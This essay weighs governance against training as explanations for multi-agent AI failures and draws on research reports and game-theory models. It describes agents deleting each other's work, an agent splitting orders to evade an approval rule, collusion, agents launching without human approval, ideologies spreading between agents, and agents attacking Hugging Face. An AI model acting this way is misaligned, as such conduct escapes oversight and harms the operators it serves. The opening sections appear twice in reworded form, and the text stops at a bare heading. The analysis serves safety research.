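# Are multi-agent AI failures caused by missing governance or by how each model is trained?

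## What are the two explanations?

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone planned it. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The agent plans, runs a command or sends a message, reads the result, and plans again until it finishes or gets stuck.

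*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that few organisations connected their agents on purpose in mid-2026, but that agents could still run into one another through shared documents, calendars and codebases. When they do, they sometimes repeat each other's mistakes, talk each other into wrong answers, fix prices or wreck each other's work, and it can be hard to point to one agent that misbehaved. The governance explanation is that these failures occur because no enforced rule governs the interaction. The training explanation is that they occur because training gave the individual models the wrong dispositions or too little skill.

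### One server, two orders

Suppose a company runs a server program written in Python. One manager tells an agent to rewrite it in Rust, and another manager tells a second agent to rewrite it in Go. Neither agent has any information about the other, and both have administrator rights on the machine. The Rust agent installs its version. The Go agent finds an unfamiliar program where its own should be, removes it and installs the Go version. The Rust agent then finds its work gone and puts it back. Nothing stops either agent, so they can keep replacing each other's work indefinitely. The case simplifies an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set three agents to work on one server, and they turned to sabotage.

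One possible explanation is a governance gap, the absence of an enforced rule where the system needs one. The harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and permissions, let both agents overwrite anything. The company also had no enforcement layer, meaning a mechanism outside the model that checks, blocks, records or penalises what agents do, whatever they intend. A lock that let only one agent install software would have been such a layer, as would a monitor that froze the server after the second overwrite and called a human.

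The other explanation is how the agents were trained. During training, a developer adjusts the numbers inside a model, first so that it predicts text and later so that its behaviour scores well with human raters or on tasks with a checkable result. This leaves the model with skills and with dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways. A competent engineer who found a stranger's program on the server would probably ask whose it was before deleting it, but the agents did not ask. They may have lacked the skill to infer that somebody else had a conflicting job, or training may have favoured finishing the task over stopping to check.

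Either a lock or a habit of asking first would have saved the server. The company had neither, so pointing out that one was missing does very little to settle which explanation is right.

### Faults in the task itself

Another possible cause, which belongs to neither explanation, is a specification fault. This is an error in the task itself, such as an impossible goal or conflicting orders to two agents. Here, the managers gave orders that no pair of agents, however good, could both carry out. A lock would have kept the server running but left one manager without the new version. Agents that stopped to ask would have revealed the conflict, but a human would still have had to choose a language. Training and enforcement affect how much damage a specification fault does, but only the people who set the tasks can remove it.

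*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented retail example with the same structure but less obvious instructions. One agent's goal is to keep products in stock, and another's is to minimise the money tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders three months of reserves, and the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent marks everything as critical, and the cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000. The stock agent then splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. Both agents do well by their own metrics while the company loses its bulk discounts and swings between shortage and surplus.

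Reid and colleagues file this case under mixed motives, their term for agents with distinct goals that partly conflict. But the conflict was already in the two targets before either agent acted. The example also contains an enforced rule, the approval threshold, which failed because the stock agent found a way around it. So a reader could blame the targets, the weak rule, or an agent that evades approval when it is an obstacle, and the example supports all three explanations.

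Specification faults are different from the "specification-execution gap" that Reid and colleagues' 2026 report describes, which is the difference between what a person meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it while working. In that case the instruction may be sensible and the agent may misread it, which suggests a problem with the model's skill. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because most instructions leave something unsaid, and how much a competent agent should fill in is a matter of judgement.

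### Three strengths of each explanation

The governance explanation and the training explanation can each mean any of three things. Some of these claims need much more evidence than others.

| Strength of the claim | Governance explanation | Training explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | A missing enforced rule accounts for the failures, and the models' training is irrelevant to them. | Wrong dispositions or too little skill account for the failures, and missing rules are irrelevant to them. |
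| Insufficiency | Better training cannot be sufficient to prevent the failures. | Better enforcement cannot be sufficient to prevent the failures. |
| Repair | Enforcement is the cheaper or more reliable repair. | Better training is the cheaper or more reliable repair. |

The two exclusive claims cannot both be true of the same failure, though each could be true of a different one. The two insufficiency claims can both be true, in which case a safe system needs both well-trained agents and enforced rules, and there is little reason to argue about whether training or missing governance is "the" cause.

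The repair claims concern cost and reliability, so they are weak evidence about causes. A better lock can stop thefts from a shop even if the old lock didn't cause anyone to steal. Similarly, a company could find that a lock on the server is the cheapest remedy even if bad training is the main reason its agents fight. If enforcement works, that is therefore weak support for the claim that missing governance is the only cause, and the same caution applies when retraining works.

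Whether better training is enough also depends largely on what "better training" means. If it means making each model behave well when tested alone, it is easy to believe that training will not be enough, because the tests never include another agent. If it includes training models in groups, with both rivals and partners, the claim that training is insufficient becomes much harder to defend. "Better enforcement" is also ambiguous. A company can always prevent failures between agents by forbidding them to act, so the claim that enforcement is insufficient only makes sense if the agents must remain useful.

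### Two senses of "governance"

Inside a running system, governance means runtime controls: permissions, locks, monitors and sanctions that operate while the agents work. Between organisations, it means standards, audits, contracts and law. Both kinds of governance can have gaps, but the gaps are fixed in different ways. If the two agents on the server belong to one company, its engineers can install a lock the same afternoon. If one belongs to a supplier, the company may first need an agreement about who may change what and who pays when something breaks. For this reason, Reid and colleagues' 2026 report sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share.

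These senses of governance are easy to confuse because rules between organisations often work by requiring runtime controls. A law can oblige companies to keep agents from overwriting each other's work, but software has to prevent the overwrite. An organisation can also have complete authority over its agents and still lack the runtime control it needs. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report assumes that one organisation configures and deploys every agent, and it still lists six ways for the group to fail. So the presence of a responsible owner does not count against the governance explanation. To test that explanation, we need to know whether anything enforced the rule when the failure happened.

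### Who holds which view

The main statements of the governance view stop short of the exclusive claim, though some of their sentences come close to it.

Both reports by Reid and colleagues come from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with support from the Australian government. In the 2025 report, they warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Yet several of the six failure modes they describe originate within the models. Agents built on the same base model share blind spots, agents that have learned a tendency to agree go along with a wrong majority, and agents that model their partners badly fail to pass on what those partners need. Reid and colleagues emphasise unreliable models over deceptive ones because they think most present risks to organisations come from too little capability. Their diagnosis therefore draws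 substantially on the training explanation, though they conclude that organisations must govern the group of agents.

The 2026 report states the governance case more sharply. It argues that failures "do not decompose across individual agents" and that governance therefore has to target the system of interacting agents. The quoted phrase can be read in two ways, and I think the choice between them matters.

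## What are the two explanations?

A multi-agent AI system is a set of two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone planned it. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. The model is usually a large language model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The agent plans, runs a command or sends a message, reads the result, and plans again until it finishes or gets stuck.

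*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 few organisations connected their agents on purpose, but agents could still encounter one another through shared documents, calendars and codebases. In some of these encounters, agents repeat each other's mistakes, persuade each other of wrong answers, fix prices or ruin each other's work, and it can be hard to identify one agent that misbehaved. The governance explanation is that such failures occur because no enforced rule governs the interaction. The training explanation is that they occur because training gave the individual models the wrong dispositions or too little skill.

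### One server, two orders

Suppose a company runs a server program written in Python. One manager tells an agent to rewrite it in Rust, and another manager tells a second agent to rewrite it in Go. Neither agent is told about the other, and both have administrator rights on the machine. The Rust agent installs its version. The Go agent finds an unfamiliar program in its place, removes it and installs the Go version. The Rust agent then finds its work gone and puts it back. Nothing stops either agent, so this can go on all night. The example simplifies an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set three agents to work on one server, and they turned to sabotage.

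One possible cause of the failure is the harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Here the harness let both agents overwrite anything. The company also had no enforcement layer, meaning a mechanism outside the model that checks, blocks, records or penalises what agents do, whatever they intend. Such a layer could have been a lock that let only one agent install software, or a monitor that froze the server after the second overwrite and called a human. The absence of an enforced rule where the system needs one is called a governance gap.

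The other explanation is how the agents were trained. During training, a developer adjusts the numbers inside a model, first so that it predicts text and later so that its behaviour scores well with human raters or on tasks with a checkable result. This gives the model skills and also dispositions, or tendencies to act one way rather than another. A competent engineer who found a stranger's program on the server would probably ask whose it was before deleting it, but the agents did not ask. They may have lacked the skill to infer that somebody else had a conflicting job, or training may have favoured finishing the task over stopping to check.

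Either a governance measure, such as a lock, or agents trained to ask first would have saved the server. The company had neither, so the absence of one does little to show which explanation is right.

### Faults in the task itself

Another possible cause, which neither explanation covers, is a specification fault, meaning an error in the task itself, such as an impossible goal or conflicting orders to two agents. The managers gave conflicting orders, so no pair of agents, however good, could have carried out both. A lock would have kept the server running but left one manager without the new version. Agents that stopped to ask would have revealed the conflict, but a human would still have had to choose a language. Training and enforcement affect how much damage a specification fault does, but only the people who set the tasks can remove it.

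*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented retail example with the same structure but less obvious instructions. One agent must keep products in stock, and another must minimise the money tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders three months of reserves, and the cash agent delays the orders. When the stock agent marks everything as critical, the cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000. The stock agent then splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. Both agents do well by their own metrics, but the company loses its bulk discounts and swings between shortage and surplus.

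Reid and colleagues classify this case as mixed motives, their term for agents with distinct goals that partly conflict. But the two targets conflicted before either agent acted. The approval threshold, a rule in the example, also failed because the stock agent got around it. So the example supports blaming the targets, the weak rule, or an agent that evades approval when approval gets in its way.

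A specification fault is easy to confuse with what Reid and colleagues (2026) call the "specification-execution gap", the difference between what a person meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it while working. In the second case, the instruction may be sensible and the agent may misread it, which suggests a problem with the model's skill. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because most instructions leave something unsaid, and how much a competent agent should fill in is a matter of judgement.

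### Three strengths of each explanation

Blaming missing governance can mean any of three things, and so can blaming training. Some of these claims need much more evidence than others.

| Strength of the claim | Governance explanation | Training explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | A missing enforced rule accounts for the failures, and the models' training is irrelevant to them. | Wrong dispositions or too little skill account for the failures, and missing rules are irrelevant to them. |
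| Insufficiency | Better training cannot be sufficient to prevent the failures. | Better enforcement cannot be sufficient to prevent the failures. |
| Repair | Enforcement is the cheaper or more reliable repair. | Better training is the cheaper or more reliable repair. |

A single failure cannot be caused only by missing governance and also only by training, though each explanation could be true of a different failure. The claims that training alone is not enough and that governance alone is not enough are compatible. If both are true, a safe system needs well-trained agents and enforced rules, and there is little reason to argue about which is "the" cause.

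The repair claims concern cost and reliability, so they imply less about causes than they seem to. A company could find that a lock on the server is the cheapest remedy even if bad training is the main reason its agents conflict. A successful repair by enforcement is therefore only weak support for the exclusive governance claim, and successful retraining is likewise only weak support for the claim that training is the cause.

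Much also depends on what counts as "better training". If it means training each model to behave well on its own, it is easy to believe that better training won't be enough, because the model never encounters another agent during training. That claim is much harder to defend if better training includes training models in groups, against rivals and alongside partners. "Better enforcement" is also ambiguous. A company can always prevent failures between agents by forbidding them to act, so the claim that enforcement is insufficient is meaningful only if the agents must remain useful.

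### Two senses of "governance"

Inside a system, governance means runtime controls such as permissions, locks, monitors and sanctions. Between organisations, it means standards, audits, contracts and law. If the two agents on the server belong to one company, its engineers can install a lock the same afternoon. If one belongs to a supplier, the company may first need an agreement about who may change what and who pays when something breaks. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments by how much governance the agents share.

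People easily confuse the two senses of governance because rules between organisations often work by requiring runtime controls. A law can oblige companies to keep agents from overwriting each other's work, but software has to prevent the overwrite. An organisation can also have complete authority over its agents and still lack a control it needs. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues assume that one organisation configures and deploys every agent, and they still list six ways the group can fail. So having a responsible owner does not count against the governance explanation, which depends on whether anything enforced the rule when the failure happened.

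### Who holds which view

The main statements of the governance view stop short of the exclusive claim, though some of their sentences come close to it.

Both reports by Reid's group come from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with support from the Australian government. In 2025 Reid and colleagues warned that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Yet several of the six failure modes they describe start inside the models. Agents built on the same base model share blind spots, and agents that have learned to agree go along with a majority that is wrong. The report emphasises unreliable models over deceptive ones because, they argue, most present risks to organisations come from too little capability. This diagnosis relies a good deal on the training explanation, although they conclude that organisations must govern the group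 of agents.

The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues states more sharply that failures "do not decompose across individual agents", and so governance has to target the system of interacting agents. This may mean that investigators will find no single agent at fault, or that no change to any single agent would have prevented the failure. On the server, neither agent was more at fault than the other, yet the fight could have ended if either had been in the habit of asking before deleting. Training can therefore still remedy a failure when no single agent is to blame. The report lists some effects of training among its risk factors, such as developers training models to deal with one user at a time, and it grants that more reliable single agents pass on fewer errors. Its position amounts to the insufficiency claim.

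*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for enforcement. It argues that even if every model behaved as its designers intended, groups would fail for reasons "beyond any individual agent training approach". But it also calls safety training crucial and presents its enforcement scheme as a complement to that training. The argument starts from three problems: models acquire goals that developers did not intend, models override safety principles that stand in the way of a goal, and agents that behave well alone drift into collusion. The first two are defects of training, and the paper attributes the third partly to them. So by the paper's own account, the failures it proposes to address with enforcement come largely from training.

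Crawford and Ostrom's distinction between norms and rules in human institutions clarifies what the paper means by enforcement. A norm states who must do what and under which conditions, and a rule adds an "or else". For example, "Agents must not delete each other's programs" is a norm. It becomes a rule when "or they lose write access for a day" is added and something is in place to detect the deletion and withdraw the access. According to Pierucci and colleagues, training supplies only norms, which an agent may override under pressure.

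The "or else" must be large enough to change which action benefits an agent most. When *a* is the combination of everyone's actions, an agent gains *u*(*a*) and receives a sanction *S*(*a*), so its net gain under the institution is *u*(*a*) − *S*(*a*). The most that any agent could gain by breaking away alone from the arrangement that is best for the group is Δ*u*. If the sanction for breaking away exceeds Δ*u*, no agent benefits from doing so, and compliance becomes the rational strategy "regardless of internal dispositions".

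The claim of independence from dispositions is too strong. The inequality assumes that the monitor catches every violation; if it catches one in four, the sanction must exceed four times the gain. It also assumes that the agent's choices respond to penalties, which is itself a disposition. A block doesn't need that assumption, because an agent without write access cannot delete the program, however it was trained. *Institutional AI* includes both fines and restrictions, since an agent that breaks a rule can lose access to some actions. The claim fits those restrictions much better than it fits the fines, which the same group later tested in a simulated market.

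Pierucci and colleagues support the repair claim with an argument about scale. Verifying *N* agents directly means checking each agent and each of the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 pairs for 100 agents. A set of rules needs checking once, and after that only the monitoring work grows with the number of agents. This comparison is too favourable to enforcement. If the 100 agents are copies of one model, a single round of training changes all of them, so the pairs are hardly 4,950 separate problems. And checking the rules once is enough only if no agent later finds a loophole like the $9,999 order. The argument is more convincing for a mix of agents from many developers.

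Anthropic comes close to stating the training explanation outright, though it wants changes to governance as well. It reports that all the models it tested understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that consensus is not proof, but that they lack the disposition to act on this knowledge unprompted. The company calls for "strong multiagent alignment", where alignment means making models behave as people intend. Yet it also concludes that aligning models individually does not produce coordination, and it asks for redesigned social and computing systems as well as environments that would put social pressure on agents.

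Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, combines the views differently. Anderson holds that safety often fails at composition, meaning that a group of agents may lack a property that each agent has. But the post also links recent cases of unsanctioned coordination, in which agents cooperate through channels or for purposes that their operators did not permit, to how developers train agents to work under other agents. Anderson also argues that enforcement is not enough. If bad behaviour scores well in training and the developer adds another model as a monitor, training will push the agents to misbehave more subtly, or to collude in hiding it, as long as the behaviour is still rewarded. This is a serious objection to monitors that operate during training. It has less force against permission limits that make the act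 impossible, although agents may then look for a different act with the same effect.

### Who would have to make the repair

Each explanation makes a different party responsible for fixing the failures. If runtime controls are missing, the organisation that deploys the agents and configures the harness has to add them. If rules between organisations are missing, platform operators, standards bodies and governments have to create them. If the models have the wrong dispositions, their developers have to train them differently. If the orders conflict, the managers who wrote them have to talk to each other.

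These parties have different options. A company that rents a model from a developer usually cannot retrain it, so enforcement may be the only repair available, whatever caused the failure. Reid and colleagues quote GitHub engineers who described unreliable exchanges between agents as "missing structure, not model capability", a diagnosis that leaves the repair to whoever builds the system. A developer cannot inspect every harness its customers will use, and good dispositions are the one safeguard that stays with the model in all of them. Anthropic trains Claude and also supplies Claude Code, a harness for it, so it could make either repair. For such a company, the dispute is partly about where to spend its engineers' time.

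## Can agents that each behave well still fail as a group?

The claim that better training can never be enough is true only if there is at least one case in which every agent is well trained and the group still fails. A shared stock of fish is a good place to look for one, because the arithmetic is short and no one has to intend harm.

Suppose a fishery holds at most 100 tonnes, and whatever the boats leave in the water doubles each month up to that limit. Five agents fish there. If each takes 10 tonnes, they leave 50, the 50 grows back to 100, and they can carry on for ever. If each takes 12, they leave 40, which grows to 80. The next month they leave 20, which grows to 40. In the third month they want 60 tonnes and find only 40, so they take the lot and the fishery is finished. (GovSim, a simulation that researchers use to test language models, has a fishery much like this one.)

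These sums don't explain why any agent would take 12. The agents might face a social dilemma, lack information about one another, faithfully serve people whose interests conflict, or share the water with agents that have no restraint. Better training deals with some of these causes much more easily than others.

### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Suppose the five agents are taking 10 tonnes each and one of them decides to take 11. The boats leave 49 tonnes, which grows to 98, so the group can take only 48 tonnes the next month if it wants the stock to recover. That is two tonnes less than before, but all five share the cut, so the agent that caused it gains 1 tonne and loses 0.4. If all five take 11, they leave 45 tonnes, the stock grows to 90, and they can take only 40 the next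 month, so each gains one tonne and loses two.

Training could prevent this kind of failure. Suppose an agent values a tonne lost by another agent at *w* tonnes of its own. The other four lose 1.6 tonnes between them, so the extra tonne is worth 1 − 0.4 − 1.6*w* to the agent, which is negative when *w* exceeds 0.375. The necessary weight rises in a bigger fleet, but never above one half. A developer who could train all the agents to care this much about others, and to do the sum correctly, would remove the dilemma without any enforced rule. A reliable fine of 0.7 tonnes for taking an eleventh tonne would also remove it, even if the agents cared only about themselves.

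### Missing information

That calculation was for five agents. In general, the fair share is 50/*n* tonnes, where *n* is the number of agents fishing, so it is 10 tonnes for five agents and 5 tonnes for ten. An agent that doesn't know *n* can't work out its share. Training in ethics, ecology or arithmetic can't supply *n*, because it is a fact about this fishery in this month. If ten agents each try to be fair by taking the 10 tonnes that would be right for five, they empty the fishery in the first month.

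Skill helps to some extent, since an agent could start with a small catch and watch the stock. But the stock is limited to 100 tonnes and refills completely after any total catch up to 50 tonnes, so an agent that sees 100 tonnes every month learns only that the fleet isn't overfishing yet. To learn more, it would have to raise its catch until the stock failed to refill, while the others might be doing the same. This kind of trial and error can work where mistakes show early and agents can undo them.

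A list of who is fishing would help much more, and an agent can't get that list from its training. But a list doesn't quite fit the governance explanation, because it needs to be backed by penalties only if some agents have a reason to stay off it or to lie about their catch.

### Principals who want different things

A principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for. The two principals in the server example were managers at the same company, so somebody above them could have picked a language. Separate companies may have nobody above them, and their interests may really be opposed. Suppose one agent works for a company that sells fish, and another works for a company that runs diving trips and wants at least 90 tonnes of fish in the water at all times. Meeting that demand would limit the whole fleet to 10 tonnes a month. Neither company's orders are mistaken, and each agent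 is doing its job.

Well-trained agents would probably handle this better than badly trained ones. They might suggest fishing in one bay and diving in another, or at least tell their principals about the conflict before doing any damage. But an agent can negotiate well without knowing who has the better claim to the fish. A developer could train agents to put the common good ahead of their principals' orders, but the developer would then be deciding what the common good is, and few companies would want an agent that might side with their competitors.

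Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in an early version of *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give an example with higher stakes. Two countries each run an AI system that watches for cyber threats, and both systems detect a serious weakness in the world's undersea cables. Each system can act at once, wait for its own side's approval, or switch itself off. If both wait, the countries coordinate and each gets a payoff of 6. If both act, they interfere with each other and each gets 3. If one acts while the other waits, the one that acts gets 4 and the one that waits gets 2.

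Each system would wait if the other were off, because waiting is then worth 5 and acting is worth 4. It would also wait if it expected the other to wait. But if it expected the other to act, it would do better by acting too, and when both act, each gets 3.

With these payoffs, a system should wait if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that the other will wait. Fairly modest assurance would therefore keep both waiting, but it is hard to find a source for it. Agrawal and colleagues suppose that developers make conservative assumptions about adversaries, which makes both systems more likely to act. Training the systems to be more trusting would make them more likely to wait, but it may be a mistake to trust a rival's system that nobody on your side can inspect.

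### Mixed populations

So far every agent has meant well, at least towards its own principal. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats whose crews hear over the radio that there are whales ahead. Ninety boats turn back, while ten carry on and come home with a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time.

The worry depends on somebody rewarding the unrestrained agents. Suppose owners choose agents by their results, and unrestrained agents catch 12 tonnes for every 10 that restrained agents catch. If each type's share of the fleet grows in proportion to its catch, the ratio of unrestrained to restrained agents rises by a fifth every month. If unrestrained agents start with one boat in ten, they become the majority after 13 months, even though no agent's dispositions have changed.

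Restrained agents can't do much about this through their own good behavior. If four of the five agents in the original fishery take 12 tonnes each and one sticks to 10, the stock starts the first three months at 100, 84 and 52 tonnes and still runs out in the third. The restrained agent could save the fishery by cutting its own catch to 2 tonnes, but it would then be supporting the other four's larger catches indefinitely.

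Better training would prevent this kind of failure if it reached every agent. The ten boats had the wrong dispositions, so in one sense training explains their failure. But no single developer trains the whole fleet, and Bariach and Law expect any digital environment to include some agents that somebody has deliberately left unaligned. Getting every developer to train its models well would probably take a rule between organisations. Bariach and Law do grant that safer agents are likely to make an environment safer. They are a little too bleak when they describe agents as unrestrained by norms, reputation or law, because the companies that run the agents are subject to all three, although a fine would affect a company long after its agent had benefited from a bigger catch.

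### When agents stop asking permission

An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when each agent is corrigible alone. Their proof extends the off-switch game, a model Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017.

In that game, one agent is considering an action worth *u* to a human, but has only a belief about *u*. It can act, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait and let the human decide. Waiting helps because the human knows *u* and will usually block a harmful action. But the human is fallible, and approves the action with probability e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1), where β measures how erratic the human is. The human nearly always chooses correctly when β is close to zero, and chooses almost at random when β is very large. The agent counts as corrigible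 if it expects waiting to be at least as good as both acting and switching off.

If the agent's belief about *u* is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). When σ and β are both 1, for example, |μ| can be at most 0.5. An unsure agent waits for the human because it expects to gain more from the human's knowledge than it loses from the human's mistakes. An agent that is confident enough that the action is good or bad decides by itself.

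Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign under the same marketing manager. Each agent believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and that the other's is worth −0.48, again with σ and β equal to 1. Both agents are just inside the limit of 0.5, so each would wait if the other were off. Agrawal and colleagues call such agents "individually corrigible". If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and together they are worth 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂.

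Suppose agent 1 expects agent 2 to launch without asking. If agent 1 waits, the manager can run both campaigns or only the second one, which agent 1 thinks is a bad campaign. What matters to agent 1 is therefore the difference that its own campaign makes:

*z* = (0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂) − *u*₂ = 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂

Agent 1 believes *z* has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. This variance replaces σ² in the formula, which lowers the limit to 0.16, so agent 1 launches too. Agent 2 reasons the same way about agent 1, with a mean of 0.576 and a limit of 0.36.

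Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 did, but agent 1 expects 0.41 from launching while agent 2 waits and only 0.39 from waiting as well. So both launch. This is the only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of definite choices that neither agent would want to change on its own. By their own estimates, both agents do worse than if both had waited. Agent 1 expects −0.10 instead of 0.39, and agent 2 expects 0.10 instead of 0.40.

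The step with *z* is most of the general proof. Once the other agent has acted, choosing between acting and waiting is the same problem as the single-agent game, with *z* in place of *u*. If the values of the two actions simply add, *z* equals *u*₁ and the other agent's action doesn't affect the choice, so any number of agents that would each wait alone also wait together. If the values don't simply add, *z* can exceed the limit even when *u*₁ doesn't. A fixed bonus is enough to cause this. An agent with a mean of 0.4 would wait alone, but if running both campaigns brings in an extra 0.15, the mean becomes 0.55 and the agent launches whenever it expects the other to. Two agents with identical beliefs can both launch for this reason, so the result doesn't depend on the odd mixture of optimism and pessimism in the advertising example.

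Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under many other ways of combining the two values. Their model leaves a lot out. The agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and don't learn, although each knows what the other believes. The human manager sees the true values. The failure also requires the agents to think that the manager makes mistakes. The limit σ²/(2β) grows without bound as β approaches zero, so an agent that trusted the manager completely would be willing to wait. The agents must also be able to launch without the manager, and removing that permission would solve the problem without changing anyone's beliefs.

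The theorem calls an agent corrigible if it calculates each time whether waiting is the better choice, and finds that it is when no other agents are around. If training had instead given the agents a fixed habit of asking first, whatever the others were doing, they would have waited in the advertising case too. The theorem is therefore very good evidence that testing agents one at a time can't certify a group of them, but much weaker evidence that no training could produce a safe group.

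### The same model, alone and in company

One way to look for this with real models is to give the same model the same job alone and in a group. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In ten of the tasks, a client asks a consultancy for a plan, such as how a regional bank could increase its profits. Each of these is based on a US federal agency's action against a real company. The agents in the group have job titles and email one another, and one of them writes the final proposal. The lone agent also receives the list of roles and an instruction to simulate the discussion. In the other two tasks, a team of coding agents builds a news recommender or a system that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

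Another model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, using a rubric based on the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Groups scored higher than lone agents on business value but lower on ethics, where lone agents led by 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of that gap arises because lone agents refused the job more often and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but they still led by 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. On a plan to sell more painkillers, for example, the lone agent averaged 5.16 and the group 3.42. Human raters also scored 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave lone agents 0.72 and groups 0.38, where the model had given 0.85 and 0.42. The gap is therefore probably not just a product of the model's grading, though the human raters found a somewhat smaller one.

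The transcripts suggest how it happens. Managers split the work into pieces, and an agent that only had to produce a financial projection didn't consider whom the plan might hurt. When agents did raise ethical concerns, the others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, a coding agent came up with a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the strategy anyway.

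These agents behaved fairly well alone but worse in a group, where each did something that a conscientious employee wouldn't do. Each one left the ethical constraint out of the instructions it passed on, excluded the colleague who objected, or approved a plan it had reason to doubt. They seem to have lacked some of the dispositions and skills that group work requires.

Shen and colleagues used the newer Opus 4.5 to check this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks fell from 0.483 with Opus 4.1 to 0.045 with Opus 4.5, and in the sepsis task from 0.154 to 0.007. In the news task it stayed at about 0.142, although lone agents and groups both improved by about 0.21. Changing only the model therefore nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. Shen and colleagues take this to mean that the new model specifically reduced the harm done by group work. The model may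 instead have been more careful everywhere, with the improvement showing mainly in groups because lone agents already scored near the top of the scale. Either way, the improvement came from the model, which counts against the claim that training can't be sufficient. The news task gives that claim some support, but only limited support, because further training could achieve more than one model upgrade did.

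Reorganising the agents helped much less. Shen and colleagues tried 90 consultancies with different hierarchies, sizes and contact lists, and the gap didn't depend strongly on any of these. Simple review steps didn't close it either. The gap is also not universal. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in groups, and groups of GPT-5-mini agents had trouble formatting their emails.

Groups can also develop a preference that their members don't seem to have. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a naming game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. According to the summary in *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, each round pairs two agents at random. They independently pick a word from a short list, and the game rewards them if they match and penalises them if they don't. After enough rounds, the whole population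 settles on one word, which can be one that an agent alone would be unlikely to choose. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

An agent might pick each of two words half the time on its first turn, but be slightly quicker to return to one of them after a mismatch. A test of first choices would show no bias, yet over hundreds of rounds with similar agents, the small difference would grow until they all used the same word. The bias would have been in how the model responds to its history with partners, so a test without partners could never detect it.

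Critics have argued that such results are "observationally equivalent to data leakage", meaning that the models might be reproducing text about such games from their training data. Ashery and colleagues defended the work in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), while accepting that more research is needed. If the critics are right, the collective bias would be even more clearly a product of training. Agreeing on a word does no harm, but the experiment matters here because the same process could lead a group to agree on something worse.

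In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with a strange idea can talk other agents into adopting it and passing it on. Six agents shared a coding project for 30 turns each. One had instructions to spread an ideology and could only send direct messages. The other five were ordinary coding agents. Two of the ideologies were mostly benign (the welfare of whales and of AI systems) and two were harmful (the dominance of one country, and of AI over humans). The researchers had another model rewrite the instructions over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best. An agent counted as infected only if it ended up clearly advocating the ideology in its own memory file.

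Whether an idea spread depended heavily on the model. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B were all susceptible to the idea of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune to it. Haiku agents did take up an idea about whales, and dropped their assignment to write code for translating whale calls instead. Some Gemini agents that had been converted planned to "purge" colleagues that hadn't, although attempts at seriously harmful actions were rare. Ideas also spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass the idea on.

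A brief warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost completely immune, and Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now. The warning is hard to classify as governance or training. It comes from the harness, but nothing enforces it, and it works only because training has produced models that heed such warnings. Anderson reads the study as showing that the problem is currently easy to mitigate, but adds that this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread among real agents. For instance, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue, even though no one had evolved a slogan to influence them.

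### What "well trained" has to mean

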